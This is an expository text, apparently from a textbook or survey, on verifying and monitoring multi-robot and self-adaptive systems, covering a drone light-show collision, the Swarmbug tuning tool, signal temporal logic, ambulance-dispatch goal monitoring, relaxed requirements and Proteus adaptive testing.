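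The show's centre was about 5 metres out of position, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed and collided during take-off. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The heading was also wrong by about 7°, and the misalignment moved the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators. A 7° rotation moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres, and points farther out move more. According to WDBO, the board named the pilot's failure to position the centre over the launch site as the probable cause.

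Shortly before the show, the crew's status check found that about five drones were not accepting their launch data. The crew worked on the wireless network, restarted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still had problems. The rest showed green. Evidently, a green status meant only that a drone was ready to fly its program, whether or not the program suited the site.

The NTSB found that the same 7° heading error had put the geofence too close to the audience, so the fence did not provide an independent check on the heading. In addition, the pilot's laptop still had a 5-metre buffer around the flight area, although the company had reduced it to 1 metre twelve days earlier. A drone could therefore stray farther before the fence responded.

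To find such errors, a check needs information that does not come from the setting itself. For example, averaging the drones' measured positions on the ground gives a second estimate of where the centre should be. With the centre 5 metres off, this estimate and the setting would disagree before takeoff. A second person could also check the centre with a tape measure and a map, but WDBO reports that the company had no formal procedure for independently verifying these settings. After the collisions, the pilot considered it safest to let the remaining drones finish the show, because pausing it and recovering them in mid-air would have taken several steps. They landed without further incident.

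### When avoidance and formation cancel out

Drones that sense their neighbours can steer around one that is out of place, which prevents some of these collisions. But the steering rules have settings too, and values that work in one place can cause a crash in another. In *Swarmbug*, Jung, Ahad and colleagues (2021) call this a configuration bug and present a tool that searches for better values. Engineers use the tool in simulation, between flights.

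The main example has four simulated drones, a leader and three followers (F1, F2 and F3), which fly to a destination in a diamond formation. At each step, the program treats several influences on each follower as physical forces and adds them up. One force keeps the drone in formation, and others push it away from obstacles and from drones that come too close. The two settings that matter most here are the sensing radius, which is how near an object must be before the drone reacts to it (originally 0.15 metres), and the desired distance between drones (0.7 metres).

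A moving obstacle approaches F1, which swerves towards F3. The obstacle then drives the two drones closer together and turns towards F3, which now has to avoid the obstacle, F1 and F2 while keeping its place in the diamond. Suppose the obstacle pushes F3 south with a force of 5, the two neighbours push it north with a combined force of 3, and the formation pulls it north with a force of 1.5. The net force is only 0.5 south, so F3 hardly moves and the obstacle hits it. These numbers are invented, but F3 crashed in this way in the simulation. Each force worked as its designers intended, and no line of code was faulty.

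A programmer might try to trace how the obstacle's position affects the drone's decision. The program turns the positions of the obstacle and the other drones into a grid of 500 × 500 numbers, combines this grid with others, and calculates the next position from averages over the result. The new position becomes an input to the next step. Standard tools for following data through a program would report that every part of F3's position depends on the obstacle and on nearly everything else, which is correct but doesn't help the programmer.

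Larger swarms make the tracing harder. Jung and colleagues counted data dependencies, the links through which one variable affects another, in several swarm programs. On average, a program for *n* robots had 1,693 + 1,207*n* dependencies, or 7,728 for five robots and 13,763 for ten. Programs for a single drone averaged 2,042. The count grows linearly with the number of robots, far more slowly than the number of possible operating contexts. The loops and the averaging contribute as much to the difficulty as the number of dependencies does.

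### Removing one object at a time

Swarmbug avoids the tracing and compares behaviour instead. At each time step, it calculates where the drone goes in the original flight, and where it would have gone if one object had been absent. It repeats this for every obstacle and every other drone. If P is the original position and Pᵢ is the position without object *i*, the difference is the distance between them:

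Δᵢ = ‖P − Pᵢ‖

The object's degree of causal contribution is its share of all these differences:

Dccᵢ = Δᵢ / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ)

Suppose removing the obstacle would change F3's next position by 6 centimetres, removing F1 would change it by 3, and removing F2 would change it by 1. These changes total 10 centimetres, so the obstacle contributes 60%, F1 30% and F2 10%. If the obstacle's share rises rapidly just before a crash, the obstacle is a plausible cause, and settings that change how drones respond to obstacles are worth trying.

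This measure is easy to apply because it treats the steering program as a black box. But a share does not indicate the direction or size of an obstacle's effect. An obstacle that pushes a drone to safety can have the same share as one that pushes it into a wall, and differences of 6, 3 and 1 millimetres give the same shares as before. Two objects can also hide each other's effect. If either of two pallets alone would stop a drone, removing just one changes nothing, so both get a contribution of zero.

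The number of calculations also grows with the swarm. With three obstacles, each drone in a swarm of four has six other objects around it, so the swarm needs 24 extra calculations per time step. Twenty drones with the same obstacles need 20 × 22 = 440. This is acceptable in a simulator after a crash, but in flight the calculations would take some of the drones' limited computing power away from the steering program.

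### Searching for new settings, then testing them

The tool looks for a trend in the contributions just before the crash. It then tries to strengthen the trend, reverse it, create one where there was none, or even out an excessive influence. It changes one setting at a time, generally by doubling the value or cutting it by 80%, and keeps changes that have the desired effect on the contributions. In the four-drone example, this produced two candidate changes, doubling the sensing radius to 0.3 metres and doubling the distance between drones to 1.4 metres.

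The trends are a rough guide at best. When Jung and colleagues repeated the work with 20 drones and an original sensing radius of 0.3 metres, doubling the radius again prevented the crash. This time, however, the change reversed the trend, although it had strengthened the trend in the four-drone example. An engineer could not have predicted from the trend alone which strategy to use, so the method is useful mainly because it involves trying both and testing the results.

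The tool first runs 100 ordinary simulations and records how far the starting positions and movements vary. It then places drones and obstacles at different points within this range. If the contributions in a run differ by more than 10% from those in all earlier runs, the tool treats the run as new behaviour and keeps the next tests close to it. Otherwise, it moves on to less common positions and eventually beyond the original range. In the four-drone example, the larger sensing radius passed 3,880 such tests in 20 hours and the larger spacing passed 1,211, both without a failure.

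Finally, the tool ranks the successful settings by how closely the contributions match those of the original flight. Wider spacing prevents the crash, but it makes the diamond much larger, which may be unacceptable in a light show or a narrow street. The larger sensing radius keeps the formation, so the tool ranks it higher.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on four published swarm programs, each with a known way of crashing. These were the only suitable ones left from 23 research papers and 54 public code collections, most of which had no runnable code, planned everything before the flight, or controlled drones that did not cooperate. The table shows the top-ranked change for each program, with the settings named as in the study:

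| Program | Drones | Change | Ordinary runs passed | Guided tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm | 20 | sensing radius, 0.3 to 0.6 | 100 of 100 | 4,199 of 4,199 (100%) |
| Swarmlab | 20 | r0, 10 to 20 | 100 of 100 | 4,508 of 4,537 (99%) |
| Fly-by-logic | 6 | C, 50 to 100 | 100 of 100 | 4,808 of 4,901 (98%) |
| Howard's | 20 | obst_pot_c, 1,000 to 2,000 | 100 of 100 | 5,697 of 6,311 (90%) |

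The last row shows that 100 successful runs can still miss failures. By the rule of three, those runs put the failure rate below about 3%, yet nearly 10% of the guided tests failed. Their rate was higher because they deliberately included unusual positions.

The researchers were also more lenient in the evaluation than in their description of the method, which says that a single failure is enough to discard a new setting. Only the sensing radius in the first row meets that standard. The paper reports seven valid fixes, which matches the number of settings that passed at least 90% of the guided tests. A crash in one flight out of ten would be unacceptable for drones above a crowd, although many of the tested situations may be rare in practice.

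A swarm can also pass most tests and still behave undesirably. After one change that gave more weight to avoiding obstacles, Adaptive Swarm passed 96% of the tests. But when the researchers inspected the flights, they found that drones often stalled or flew backwards when they detected an obstacle, sometimes one quite far away. The tests counted crashes and failures to reach the destination, and a drone that stalls for a long time may avoid both.

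Changing the settings cannot fix some faults. At first, the tool found no change that helped Howard's program. The contributions barely varied until just before the crash, which led the researchers to a fault in the code: it detected an obstacle only after the drone had hit it. They corrected the code by hand, and the figures in the table come from the corrected version. In Adaptive Swarm, the guided tests revealed that the leader never tried to avoid its followers, because the developer had assumed that it would always be far ahead of them. Three days of testing without the tool had not revealed this fault.

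The method also worked on ground robots. In a program that had taken third place in a NASA-funded competition, rovers kept hitting the northern wall and getting stuck in a corner. The tool examined 38 settings and found 14 possible changes. The best one added a random amount to a fixed 90° angle, and the rovers hit the wall less often. Adapting the tool to a new program took a graduate student between 10 and 18 hours, which is easier to justify for a swarm that flies every week than for a single event.

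### Two hundred successful simulations and one collision

Jung and colleagues then flew six small drones in a laboratory space of 3 × 4 × 3 metres, with white boxes as an obstacle. With the tool's sensing radius of 0.6 metres, the drones completed the flight safely. For comparison, the researchers also tested a radius of 0.4 metres, chosen by hand. With this radius, the drones had no crashes in 200 simulated runs, but followers 2 and 3 collided in the real flight.

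Based on the 200 runs, the failure rate in the simulator was below about 1.5%, but the real drones wobbled around their planned paths in the laboratory. The laboratory flights do not establish that 0.6 metres is safe either, because the researchers describe only one flight with each value. Drones that crashed in one flight out of five would still have an 80% chance of completing a single flight. The experiment is much stronger evidence that simulation alone was insufficient than that the tool had found the right value.

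Each simulation also yielded little information, because a run counted as a success whether the drones passed a metre or a centimetre apart. If many of the 200 runs included near misses, the small disturbances of a real flight could easily have turned one into a collision.

### How much room is left

Engineers can record this margin with signal temporal logic (STL), which extends linear temporal logic to measured quantities such as distance and wind speed. An STL formula is true or false, but it also has a robustness value, which indicates by how much the requirement holds or fails. A positive value means the requirement holds, a negative value means it fails, and zero can mean either.

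Suppose two drones must always stay at least 0.5 metres apart. If *d*(*t*) is the distance between them at time *t*, the robustness value is the smallest margin during the flight:

ρ = min over *t* of (*d*(*t*) − 0.5)

A monitor measures distances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 metres, one every tenth of a second. The margins are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 metres, so ρ is 0.1 metres. If the third distance had been 0.3 metres, ρ would have been −0.2 metres, and no later distance could have raised it. This matches the permanent verdict of false for a safety property.

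Of the other operators, "not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum. For "φ until ψ", the monitor goes through each moment at which ψ might come true and calculates the smaller of ψ's value at that moment and φ's lowest value before it. It then returns the largest of these values.

The wind readings from Docklands show why the formula must be chosen carefully. The five readings on the ground were 7, 5.5, 6, 15 and 7 metres per second, so their margins below the limit were 1, 2.5, 2, −7 and 1. For "the wind is always at most 8", ρ is −7, which means that a single gust had violated the requirement before launch. An operator who considers short gusts harmless can instead require that the wind never stays above the limit for more than five seconds, written in STL as "always, eventually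 within five seconds, at most 8". A crew member reported that the wind dropped back to 6 after only a second, so the margin at the gust becomes 2. Whether five seconds is short enough depends on how far a drone drifts in that time, which cannot be determined from the logic.

The margin also shows how much error in measurement or simulation the result can tolerate. With a separation margin of 0.1 metres, the requirement still holds if every distance is wrong by less than 0.1 metres. A violation can also occur between two readings that are both above 0.5 metres. If the distance between two drones can change by up to 3 metres per second, it could have fallen from 0.6 to 0.45 metres and risen again in the tenth of a second between the two middle readings. An engineer who knows this maximum rate can rule out such violations by requiring a margin of more than 0.15 metres at every reading.

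In testing, the robustness value can guide a search, as the smallest distance between robots did in the warehouse. It comes from the flight and needs no recalculation with objects removed, so it takes much less computation than the degree of causal contribution. But it doesn't show which object or setting caused the near miss. An engineer could search with robustness values and calculate the contributions only for the few flights that come close to failing.

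One number can still be misleading because it reflects only the worst moment, so a flight with one near miss can get the same value as a flight full of them. Combining requirements can also make the result depend on the units. If a formula requires both separation and moderate wind, "and" compares a margin in metres with a margin in metres per second. Engineers usually need to scale the margins first, for example by dividing each by its limit, and this scaling affects which tests rank highest in the search.

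### Decisions before the swarm leaves

Jung and colleagues warn that a setting that works for four drones may fail for eight, and that one that helps drones avoid a slow obstacle may not work for a faster one. Before take-off, a run-time check can compare the number of drones, their software versions and their settings with those in the tests. During the flight, it can compare the wind and the speed of obstacles with the tested ranges. If a value falls outside its tested range, the earlier test results no longer apply to the flight, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

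The check must also leave enough time for a response. Two drones approaching each other at 3 metres per second get 0.6 metres closer in a fifth of a second, so only an automatic response could keep them apart. A person can respond to slower changes, such as rising wind or a growing number of drones out of position. In Docklands, roughly half a minute passed between the first 45 errors and the swarm's departure for the show area. A rule that stopped the departure when, say, more than 5% of the drones were out of position would have triggered at those first 45 errors.

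After the accident, the Docklands operator added several points during the launch at which the crew must decide whether to continue, and introduced test flights by single drones to measure the wind in the show area. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an active alert for excessive wind. The manufacturer replied that this was technically possible and that it was considering it for a future version.

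## Ambulance dispatching: monitoring how far requirements are met

Ambulance dispatch software relies on assumptions, such as how long a drive across town takes and whether crews will press a button when they arrive. These assumptions may be correct when the software goes into service and wrong a year later. In 1995, Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather therefore proposed monitoring requirements while the software runs, and *Requirements-Aware Systems*, by Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues, credits them with pioneering the field. Software still needs monitoring even if it was formally verified before release. As *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explains, engineers can prove that a component works if its environment behaves as assumed, but they cannot check that assumption until they know the environment. *The Meaning of Requirements and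 Adaptation* (2012) gives faulty code as another reason to monitor.

A monitor can also check an assumption directly. In *Run-Time Model Evaluation for Requirements Model-Driven Self-Adaptation*, Welsh and Bencomo describe a server that streams video at 1,800 kilobits per second on the assumption that it has fewer than 100 simultaneous users. If a monitor finds the assumption false, the server switches to 1,200. But an assumption can fail without causing harm. The server has 250 megabits per second available, which in theory is enough for 138 users at the higher rate, so with 110 users the switch would worsen everyone's picture unnecessarily. Engineers need a record of what depends on an assumption to judge whether its failure matters.

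### Goals and who is responsible for them

A goal model is such a record. It starts with a high-level goal, which engineers refine by repeatedly asking how the system can achieve it. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde (2017) used a model of ambulance dispatching with 44 goals in *Runtime Monitoring and Resolution of Probabilistic Obstacles to System Goals*. Its top levels are roughly:

- The service resolves each incident.
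  - It mobilizes an ambulance for each reported incident.
    - It allocates an ambulance to the incident.
    - The allocated ambulance sets out.
  - The ambulance takes the patient to hospital.

These are AND-refinements, in which the service must achieve all the subgoals to achieve the goal above them. In an OR-refinement, achieving one subgoal is enough. For instance, the software could locate an ambulance by satellite or from the crew's radio reports.

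The refinement stops when a single agent can be responsible for each goal. Goal models count people as agents, so the agent may be a crew, a dispatcher or a program. A goal assigned to a program is a requirement on the software, while one assigned to a crew is an assumption about the environment. If patients reach hospital late, engineers can follow the branches down to see whether the program allocated ambulances badly or the crews set out late.

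### Scoring a goal from 0 to 1

Some goals are neither fully met nor completely missed. *A Thematic Study of Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2017) describes a method by Ramirez and Cheng that calculates how well a system satisfies a requirement with a utility function. Such a function turns measurements into a score, usually from 0 to 1. Suppose an ambulance should arrive within 8 minutes, and an arrival after 16 minutes is worthless. A simple utility function for an arrival time of *t* minutes is:

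- *u*(*t*) = 1 if *t* ≤ 8
- *u*(*t*) = (16 − *t*)/8 if 8 < *t* < 16
- *u*(*t*) = 0 if *t* ≥ 16

An ambulance that takes 10 minutes scores 0.75. Engineers can check the results of run-time tests against the same function.

An average score can hide large differences between patients. If every ambulance takes 9.6 minutes, the average is 0.8. It is also 0.8 if four out of five arrive within 8 minutes and the fifth never arrives. The satisfaction rate, the share of cases in which the service meets the goal, is 0% for the first service and 80% for the second. But like the parcel deadline, it does not measure how late an arrival is. The 2017 ambulance study uses satisfaction rates.

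### From observed events to a rate

Cailliau and van Lamsweerde give each high-level goal a required satisfaction rate, such as 80%. They also list obstacles, which are conditions that keep the system from achieving a goal. For example, an ambulance may get stuck in traffic, or a crew may forget to report its status. Obstacles have refinement trees too, and the ambulance model has 158 obstacles at the lowest level. Experts can estimate how often each occurs, but the estimates may be wrong or go out of date, so the tool measures these frequencies during operation.

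For each of the lowest obstacles, the tool builds a monitor with the verdicts true, false and undecided. A verdict of true means the obstacle occurred. At every observation, the tool starts a new copy of the monitor. Each copy is only a pointer to a state of the original, so it takes very little time to create. The tool groups the copies by the state the system was in when they started. For each group, it divides the number of true verdicts by the total number of true and false verdicts, and it takes the highest result as the obstacle's rate.

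Suppose the obstacle is that a crew does not set out within three minutes of its order. Of 40 orders to crews at their station, 4 (10%) lead to a late start. Of 10 orders to crews on the road, 2 are still undecided, and 3 of the other 8 (37.5%) lead to a late start. The obstacle's rate is the higher of the two, 37.5%, even though only 7 of the 48 decided cases (about 15%) were late. Using the highest rate is cautious, but it gives a lot of weight to states that have rarely occurred. In the study's own example, the rate is 100% after the first true verdict and 50% five observations later.

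The tool then calculates how often the obstacles block the goals above them. In an example from a flood-warning system, either of two obstacles is enough to block a goal, and their rates are 5% and 2%. The goal fails with a probability of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069, so its satisfaction rate is 93.1%. (The paper concludes that the system must adapt if the required rate is 92%, which must be a slip, since 93.1% is higher.)

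If a goal's rate is too low, the tool searches for a better set of countermeasures among those the engineers have prepared. It first finds the lowest cost at which some set reaches the required rate, then picks the set with the highest rate at that cost. A larger set can perform worse than a smaller one. In the flood-warning system, one pair raised the rate from 52% to 81% at a cost of 2, while a set of four reached only 77% at a cost of 4. The simple version of this search tries every combination, so it checks 64 sets for six countermeasures but about a billion for thirty.

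### Failures that coincide

The calculation assumes that obstacles are independent, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the service allocates an ambulance in time for 95% of incidents and gets the patient to hospital in time for 90%. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the service does both in time for 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of incidents.

Now let *q* be the share of incidents in which both subgoals fail. The share with at least one failure is 5% + 10% − *q*, so the parent goal's rate is 85% + *q*. Independence means that *q* is 0.5%. If the failures never coincide, *q* is 0, and if every late allocation also makes the patient late, *q* is 5%. The effect is different when either subgoal is enough, as with a first ambulance and a backup that succeed 95% and 90% of the time. The parent goal then fails only when both fail, so its rate is 100% − *q*:

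| How often the failures coincide | Both subgoals needed | Either subgoal enough |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 85% | 100% |
| As often as chance predicts | 85.5% | 99.5% |
| As often as possible | 90% | 95% |

When the service needs both subgoals, assuming that they fail independently shifts the estimated probability of success by at most a few percentage points, and the estimate is too low if failures tend to coincide. When one subgoal is a backup for the other, the same assumption can understate the probability of failure by a factor of ten. This matters for teams of agents because a traffic jam or a radio outage can easily stop both the first ambulance and the backup.

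Engineers can avoid the assumption by measuring the second subgoal only in incidents where the service achieved the first. If the service gets the patient to hospital in time in 90% of those incidents, it achieves the parent goal exactly 85.5% of the time. Engineers can also count how often the service achieves the parent goal, and use the subgoals only to find the cause of a problem.

### Three simulated shifts

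Cailliau and van Lamsweerde tested the method on dispatch software for a simulated Brussels with 15 ambulances, up to 10 incidents at a time and about 100 incidents in four hours. The real service had about 25 ambulances and 250 incidents a day. A simulator moved the ambulances and simulated the button presses of crews and dispatchers. The tool took about ten seconds to build its 158 monitors. It evaluated 351 basic statements every second and, every five minutes, compared the rates at which goals were met with the required rates.

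There was one simulation for each of three scenarios:

- **Rush hour:** More ambulances got stuck in traffic. The tool switched on a program that reassigns an incident when its ambulance is stuck, and also allowed more time for the drive to hospital.
- **Day and night:** Crews prefer to return to their station between incidents during the day, so the required rate for not sending them out directly from the road rose from 50% at night to 80%. The tool switched to a program that allocates ambulances at a station first.
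- **Forgotten buttons:** Late at night and early in the morning, crews often forgot to report their status. The tool activated automatic reporting.

In all three scenarios, the rate at which the goal was met rose above the required level again. This shows that the loop from monitoring to adaptation works, but it is weak evidence of better ambulance service. The researchers report no comparison with fixed countermeasures, and the engineers had already prepared a response to each problem. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot find new obstacles during operation. In the rush-hour scenario, part of the improvement came from the longer time limit, which raises the rate without getting any patient to hospital sooner.

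Adaptation was also slow. The search for countermeasures took about two minutes, which corresponded to 20 minutes of traffic because the simulator ran ten times faster than reality. Collecting enough data can take far longer. To estimate a rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the tool needs around 246 independent incidents. That is about a day's worth in Brussels, so rush hour is over long before the estimate is ready. Estimating the rate to within ten points takes about 62 incidents, or roughly six hours. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde accept that statistical accuracy limits how fast the system can adapt. They suggest including the experts' original estimates when data are scarce, which could help if conditions have not changed much since the experts made them.

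### Requirements with built-in flexibility

Engineers can also decide in advance which requirements may give way. In *RELAX* (2010), Whittle, Bencomo and colleagues present a requirements language with phrases such as "as early as possible", "as many as possible" and "as close as possible to". One of their examples is an office that synchronizes the contact lists on Alice's phones and computer:

- **Before:** Synchronization shall start when Alice enters the room and repeat every 30 minutes.
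- **After:** Synchronization shall start as early as possible after Alice enters the room and repeat at intervals as close as possible to 30 minutes.

The engineers also record which outside conditions matter (Alice's location and the actual interval), which sensors measure them, and how the requirement affects other requirements. If the network fails for ten minutes, the office can synchronize late without violating the second version.

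These phrases get their meaning from fuzzy logic, in which a value can belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1. For "roughly two", the degree might be 1 at 2.0 and fall linearly to 0 at 1.5 and 2.5, so that 2.2 is "roughly two" to a degree of 0.6. The degree indicates how well a known value fits the description, so it is not a probability. For Alice's office, an engineer might set the degree to *t*/30 for intervals *t* shorter than 30 minutes and 30/*t* for longer ones. An interval of 40 minutes then fits "as close as possible to 30 minutes" to a degree of 0.75.

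A requirement to arrive "as close as possible to 8 minutes" penalizes deviations in both directions, so an ambulance that arrives in 5 minutes would score lower than one that arrives in 8. An ambulance service should therefore ask for arrival "as early as possible".

A loosened requirement can hide a failure. If the office synchronizes only once a day, the degree is about 0.02, which is very low but not zero. Under the definition of "as early as possible", the degree also approaches zero over time without reaching it. A monitor would report a poor score but never a violation, unless someone sets a minimum. Whittle and colleagues deliberately leave such thresholds to the later design.

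Their main safeguard is that engineers first identify the requirements that must always hold and never relax them. In a case study of a smart home for Mary, a 65-year-old with high blood pressure, the fridge should recognize "as many" food packages "as possible", but the home must always raise an alarm if Mary shows no activity for too long. Another requirement is only partly relaxed. Mary's liquid intake should be as close as possible to the ideal during the day, but must reach a fixed minimum by bedtime.

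This answers the objection well if the engineers classify the requirements correctly and make the strict ones precise. The strict requirements in the case study are not yet fully precise, because the number of hours without activity before the alarm is still "to be determined". The researchers also classified the requirements themselves from a project document, and no industrial partner had yet applied the language independently.

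### Changing a requirement without starting again

Sometimes a requirement has to change while a monitor is checking it. The usual solution is to stop the monitor and start a new one, which loses track of whatever is in progress. In *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements*, Carwehl, Vogel and colleagues (2023) instead edit the monitor and keep its current state.

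Their example is a network of sensors on a patient's body. In each cycle, a central hub requests data, and the thermometer must reply within two seconds, followed by the pulse sensor within another two. The monitor is a small automaton with a state for each reply it is waiting for and an error state for a violation. Suppose an engineer adds a glucose sensor to the end of this chain after the thermometer has replied:

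| Event | Edited monitor | Restarted monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Hub requests data | waits for thermometer | waits for thermometer |
| Thermometer replies | waits for pulse sensor | waits for pulse sensor |
| Engineer adds glucose sensor | waits for pulse sensor | waits for next cycle |
| Pulse sensor replies | waits for glucose sensor | waits for next cycle |
| Glucose sensor fails to reply in time | reports violation | waits for next cycle |

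The change goes into the same queue as the sensor events. The monitor therefore handles every earlier event under the old requirement, and no change can happen halfway through a step. Engineers can also change a time limit, replace an event, remove a reply, or split the chain so that the order of replies no longer matters. If they remove the reply that the monitor is waiting for, the monitor moves on to the next one.

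On a small Arduino computer with 8 kilobytes of memory, an edit took 1.01 milliseconds on average and a restart took 5.11 milliseconds. Saving four milliseconds hardly matters when sensors have two seconds to reply. The greater benefit of editing is that the monitor continues to check the current cycle. The monitors classified all 180 test traces correctly, but those tests used fixed requirements. Carwehl and colleagues had no known correct verdicts to compare with for changing requirements, so they could only demonstrate the method on one requirement that changed five times.

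The monitor stores only its current state, not its history. If both original sensors have already replied when the engineer adds the glucose sensor, the monitor counts the request as answered and does not require a glucose reading until the next request. If the engineer splits the chain after the pulse sensor has missed its deadline, both new monitors start in the error state, including the one for the thermometer, which replied on time. Shortening a time limit can also immediately put a sensor in violation when it was still within the old limit.

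In this method, a person decides which requirements change and how, and the software only carries out the edit. Carwehl and colleagues consider full automation difficult and possibly undesirable. A system that could extend its own deadlines could easily improve its satisfaction rate, as the rush-hour simulation illustrates.

After a requirement changes, old counts may also be too coarse to give an exact satisfaction rate. They remain valid if the ambulance service raises the required rate from 50% to 80%. But if it extends the deadline from 8 minutes to 10, a record that 90 of 100 ambulances met the old deadline shows only that at least 90 met the new one. The service can recalculate the rate exactly if it stores arrival times as well as verdicts.

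## A data-mirroring network: running and adapting tests during operation

A satisfaction rate takes many cases to establish, and it may not show which function of a system is failing. Run-time tests are more specific, because each compares one result with an expected value while the system runs. But developers chose the expected values before release, for conditions that may no longer hold. *Automated Generation of Adaptive Test Plans for Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Fredericks and Cheng, presents Proteus, a framework that changes the tests as conditions change. They tried it on a simulated network of servers that store copies of the same data.

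### The network and its controllers

Companies mirror data on servers in distant places so that a fire or a broken disk at one site doesn't destroy the only copy. In the simulation, every message has to reach all the servers within a fixed budget. Each link between servers has its own cost, speed, delay and loss rate. Links fail without warning, messages get lost or arrive late, and the sensors give noisy readings.

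The network can respond by switching links on or off, and each server can change its copying protocol. With synchronous copying, the sender treats an update as complete only when the receiver has written it. With asynchronous copying, the sender collects updates and transmits them in batches. Synchronous copying puts less data at risk if the sender breaks down, but the sender has to wait for the receiver.

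The servers are agents in a broad sense. They sense their surroundings and select a protocol, and what one server sends determines which data the others hold. But they don't negotiate or pursue goals of their own, and in the goal model a network controller and an adaptation controller are responsible for the whole network. Proteus likewise treats the network as one system with one configuration at a time. The results therefore apply best to teams with a central controller, such as the warehouse robots and their traffic program, and less well to teams in which no program knows every member's settings.

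### How a correct test becomes wrong

Suppose a test expects a server to have a capacity of 100 gigabytes, and damage to the disk reduces this to 60. The server still works, and the network can send it less data. The test now fails every time, although the network handles the damage as its designers intended. If the whole disk breaks, no expected value makes sense, and the test should stop until someone replaces the disk.

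An outdated test can also pass when it should fail. A ten-second limit for distributing a message may be right for 30 servers but far too long for 15, so a fault that doubles the distribution time in the smaller network could go unnoticed.

In *Self-Adaptive Testing in the Field*, Silva, Pelliccione and Bertolino point out that the problem affects software that receives updates during operation or lets users change its configuration, as well as self-adaptive systems. Yet they found only 19 studies from 2012 to 2022 in which the tests themselves adapt.

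### A test plan for each configuration

Before release, an engineer writes an adaptive test plan for each configuration of the network. The plan begins with a default list that marks each test as active or inapplicable. Inapplicable tests never run. For example, tests of synchronous copying are inapplicable while the servers copy asynchronously. During operation, an active test that passes becomes inactive and does not run again in the same cycle.

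Proteus never deactivates or adapts the tests for safety requirements and other requirements that must always hold. In the network, these include the tests that check whether data remain available and costs stay within the budget.

A testing cycle begins when the network adopts a new configuration:

1. Proteus runs the active tests in the default list.
2. It compares each result with the expected value and with a utility function, which scores how well the network meets a related goal.
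3. If the test and the utility function disagree, it looks for a better expected value.
4. It makes the tests that passed without disagreement inactive, and leaves the adapted tests active.
5. It runs the new list and repeats the analysis, until every test has passed or the network changes its configuration again.

Suppose a plan has five tests and test 3 does not apply. If only test 4 passes in the first round, the second round consists of tests 1, 2 and 5. The next cycle in this configuration starts from the default list, so test 4 runs again. If it now fails, either the surroundings have changed or something has broken since the last cycle.

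Fredericks (2015), in *Mitigating Uncertainty at Design Time and Run Time to Address Assurance*, describes the general scheme as a feedback loop named MAPE-T, where the T stands for testing. It has the same four stages as the adaptation loop (monitor, analyse, plan and execute). MAPE-T adapts the tests while the adaptation loop runs alongside it and adapts the network to its surroundings.

An inactive test won't run again until the next cycle, even if the function it checks breaks after the test has passed. Fredericks and Cheng expect the network's own monitoring to trigger a reconfiguration in such cases, which would start a new cycle. But this helps only if the monitoring detects the fault, and tests are most valuable for the faults it misses. The description of the cycle also contradicts itself, because testing is supposed to pause once every test is inactive or inapplicable, but the safety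 tests always stay active. An implementation should keep the safety tests running during the pause.

The engineer also cannot write a separate plan for every combination of settings, because the 105 possible links between fifteen servers can be on or off in about 4 × 10³¹ ways. In practice, each plan has to cover many configurations, and the engineer must judge beforehand which tests apply to all of them. Proteus can correct the numbers in a plan, but it cannot add a test the engineer left out.

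### Scoring a test result

Proteus calculates how relevant a test is to the current conditions:

relevance = 1 − |measured − expected| / |expected + variance|

The variance here is an allowance that the engineer chooses to keep the score between 0 and 1, and has nothing to do with the variance in statistics. With an expected value of 100, a variance of 20 and a measured value of 60, the relevance is

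1 − |60 − 100| / |100 + 20| = 1 − 40/120 ≈ 0.67

In the experiment, a test passed if its relevance was at least 0.75, so this one fails. Fredericks and Cheng chose a high threshold to make Proteus adapt tests more often. With these numbers, the measured capacity can differ from 100 by at most 30 (a quarter of 120), so the test passes for any capacity from 70 to 130.

The verdict depends on the variance the engineer chooses. With a variance of 60 instead of 20, the same measurement scores exactly 0.75 and passes. The formula also penalizes deviations in both directions, like the requirement that an ambulance should arrive "as close as possible to 8 minutes". A server with a capacity of 140 therefore fails, like one with 60, even though the extra space does no harm.

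### When a test and a utility function disagree

The utility function gives a second opinion. For operating costs, it is 1 − cost/budget, so a network that spends 700 from a budget of 1,000 scores 0.3. Proteus treats only a score of 0 as a violation. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Utility above 0 | Utility of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Test passes** | True pass: no action | False pass: the network reconfigures and Proteus adapts the test |
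| **Test fails** | False failure: Proteus adapts the test | True failure: the network reconfigures and testing stops until it has done so |

(The paper uses the terms "false positive" for a false pass and "false negative" for a false failure, because "positive" means that the test passed.)

After a false pass, Proteus cannot immediately check whether the adapted test is better, because the network is already changing its configuration. Proteus has to wait for a later cycle in which the test is active. If the result of a fixed safety test conflicts with the test's utility function, Proteus does not change the test and notifies an engineer.

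The table also shows that the adaptable tests have little influence. The network reconfigures whenever the utility is 0, whether the test passes or fails. When a test fails and the utility is above 0, either the test has detected a problem that the utility function missed or the test is out of date. Proteus always treats the test as out of date, so the failure can lead to a repair only if an engineer later examines the records.

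### How Veritas finds a new expected value

To change the expected values, Proteus calls another program, Veritas, which uses an evolutionary algorithm. Veritas compares only two candidates in each generation, a parent and a child, instead of the hundreds that such algorithms often compare, because the search has to run alongside the network. *An Empirical Analysis of the Mutation Operator for Run-Time Adaptive Testing* (Fredericks, 2018) explains that Veritas randomly alters the upper and lower bounds of a test, draws a new expected value between them, and keeps whichever version of the test has the higher fitness. The engineer sets safety limits that the new values may not cross.

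For a test with a range, the fitness is

fitness = 0.4 × closeness + 0.6 × validity

Closeness is 1 if the measured value lies within the test's range. Otherwise, it is 1 − d/b, where b is the nearest bound and d is the measured value's distance from it. Validity is 1 if the measured value lies within the safety limits and 0 otherwise.

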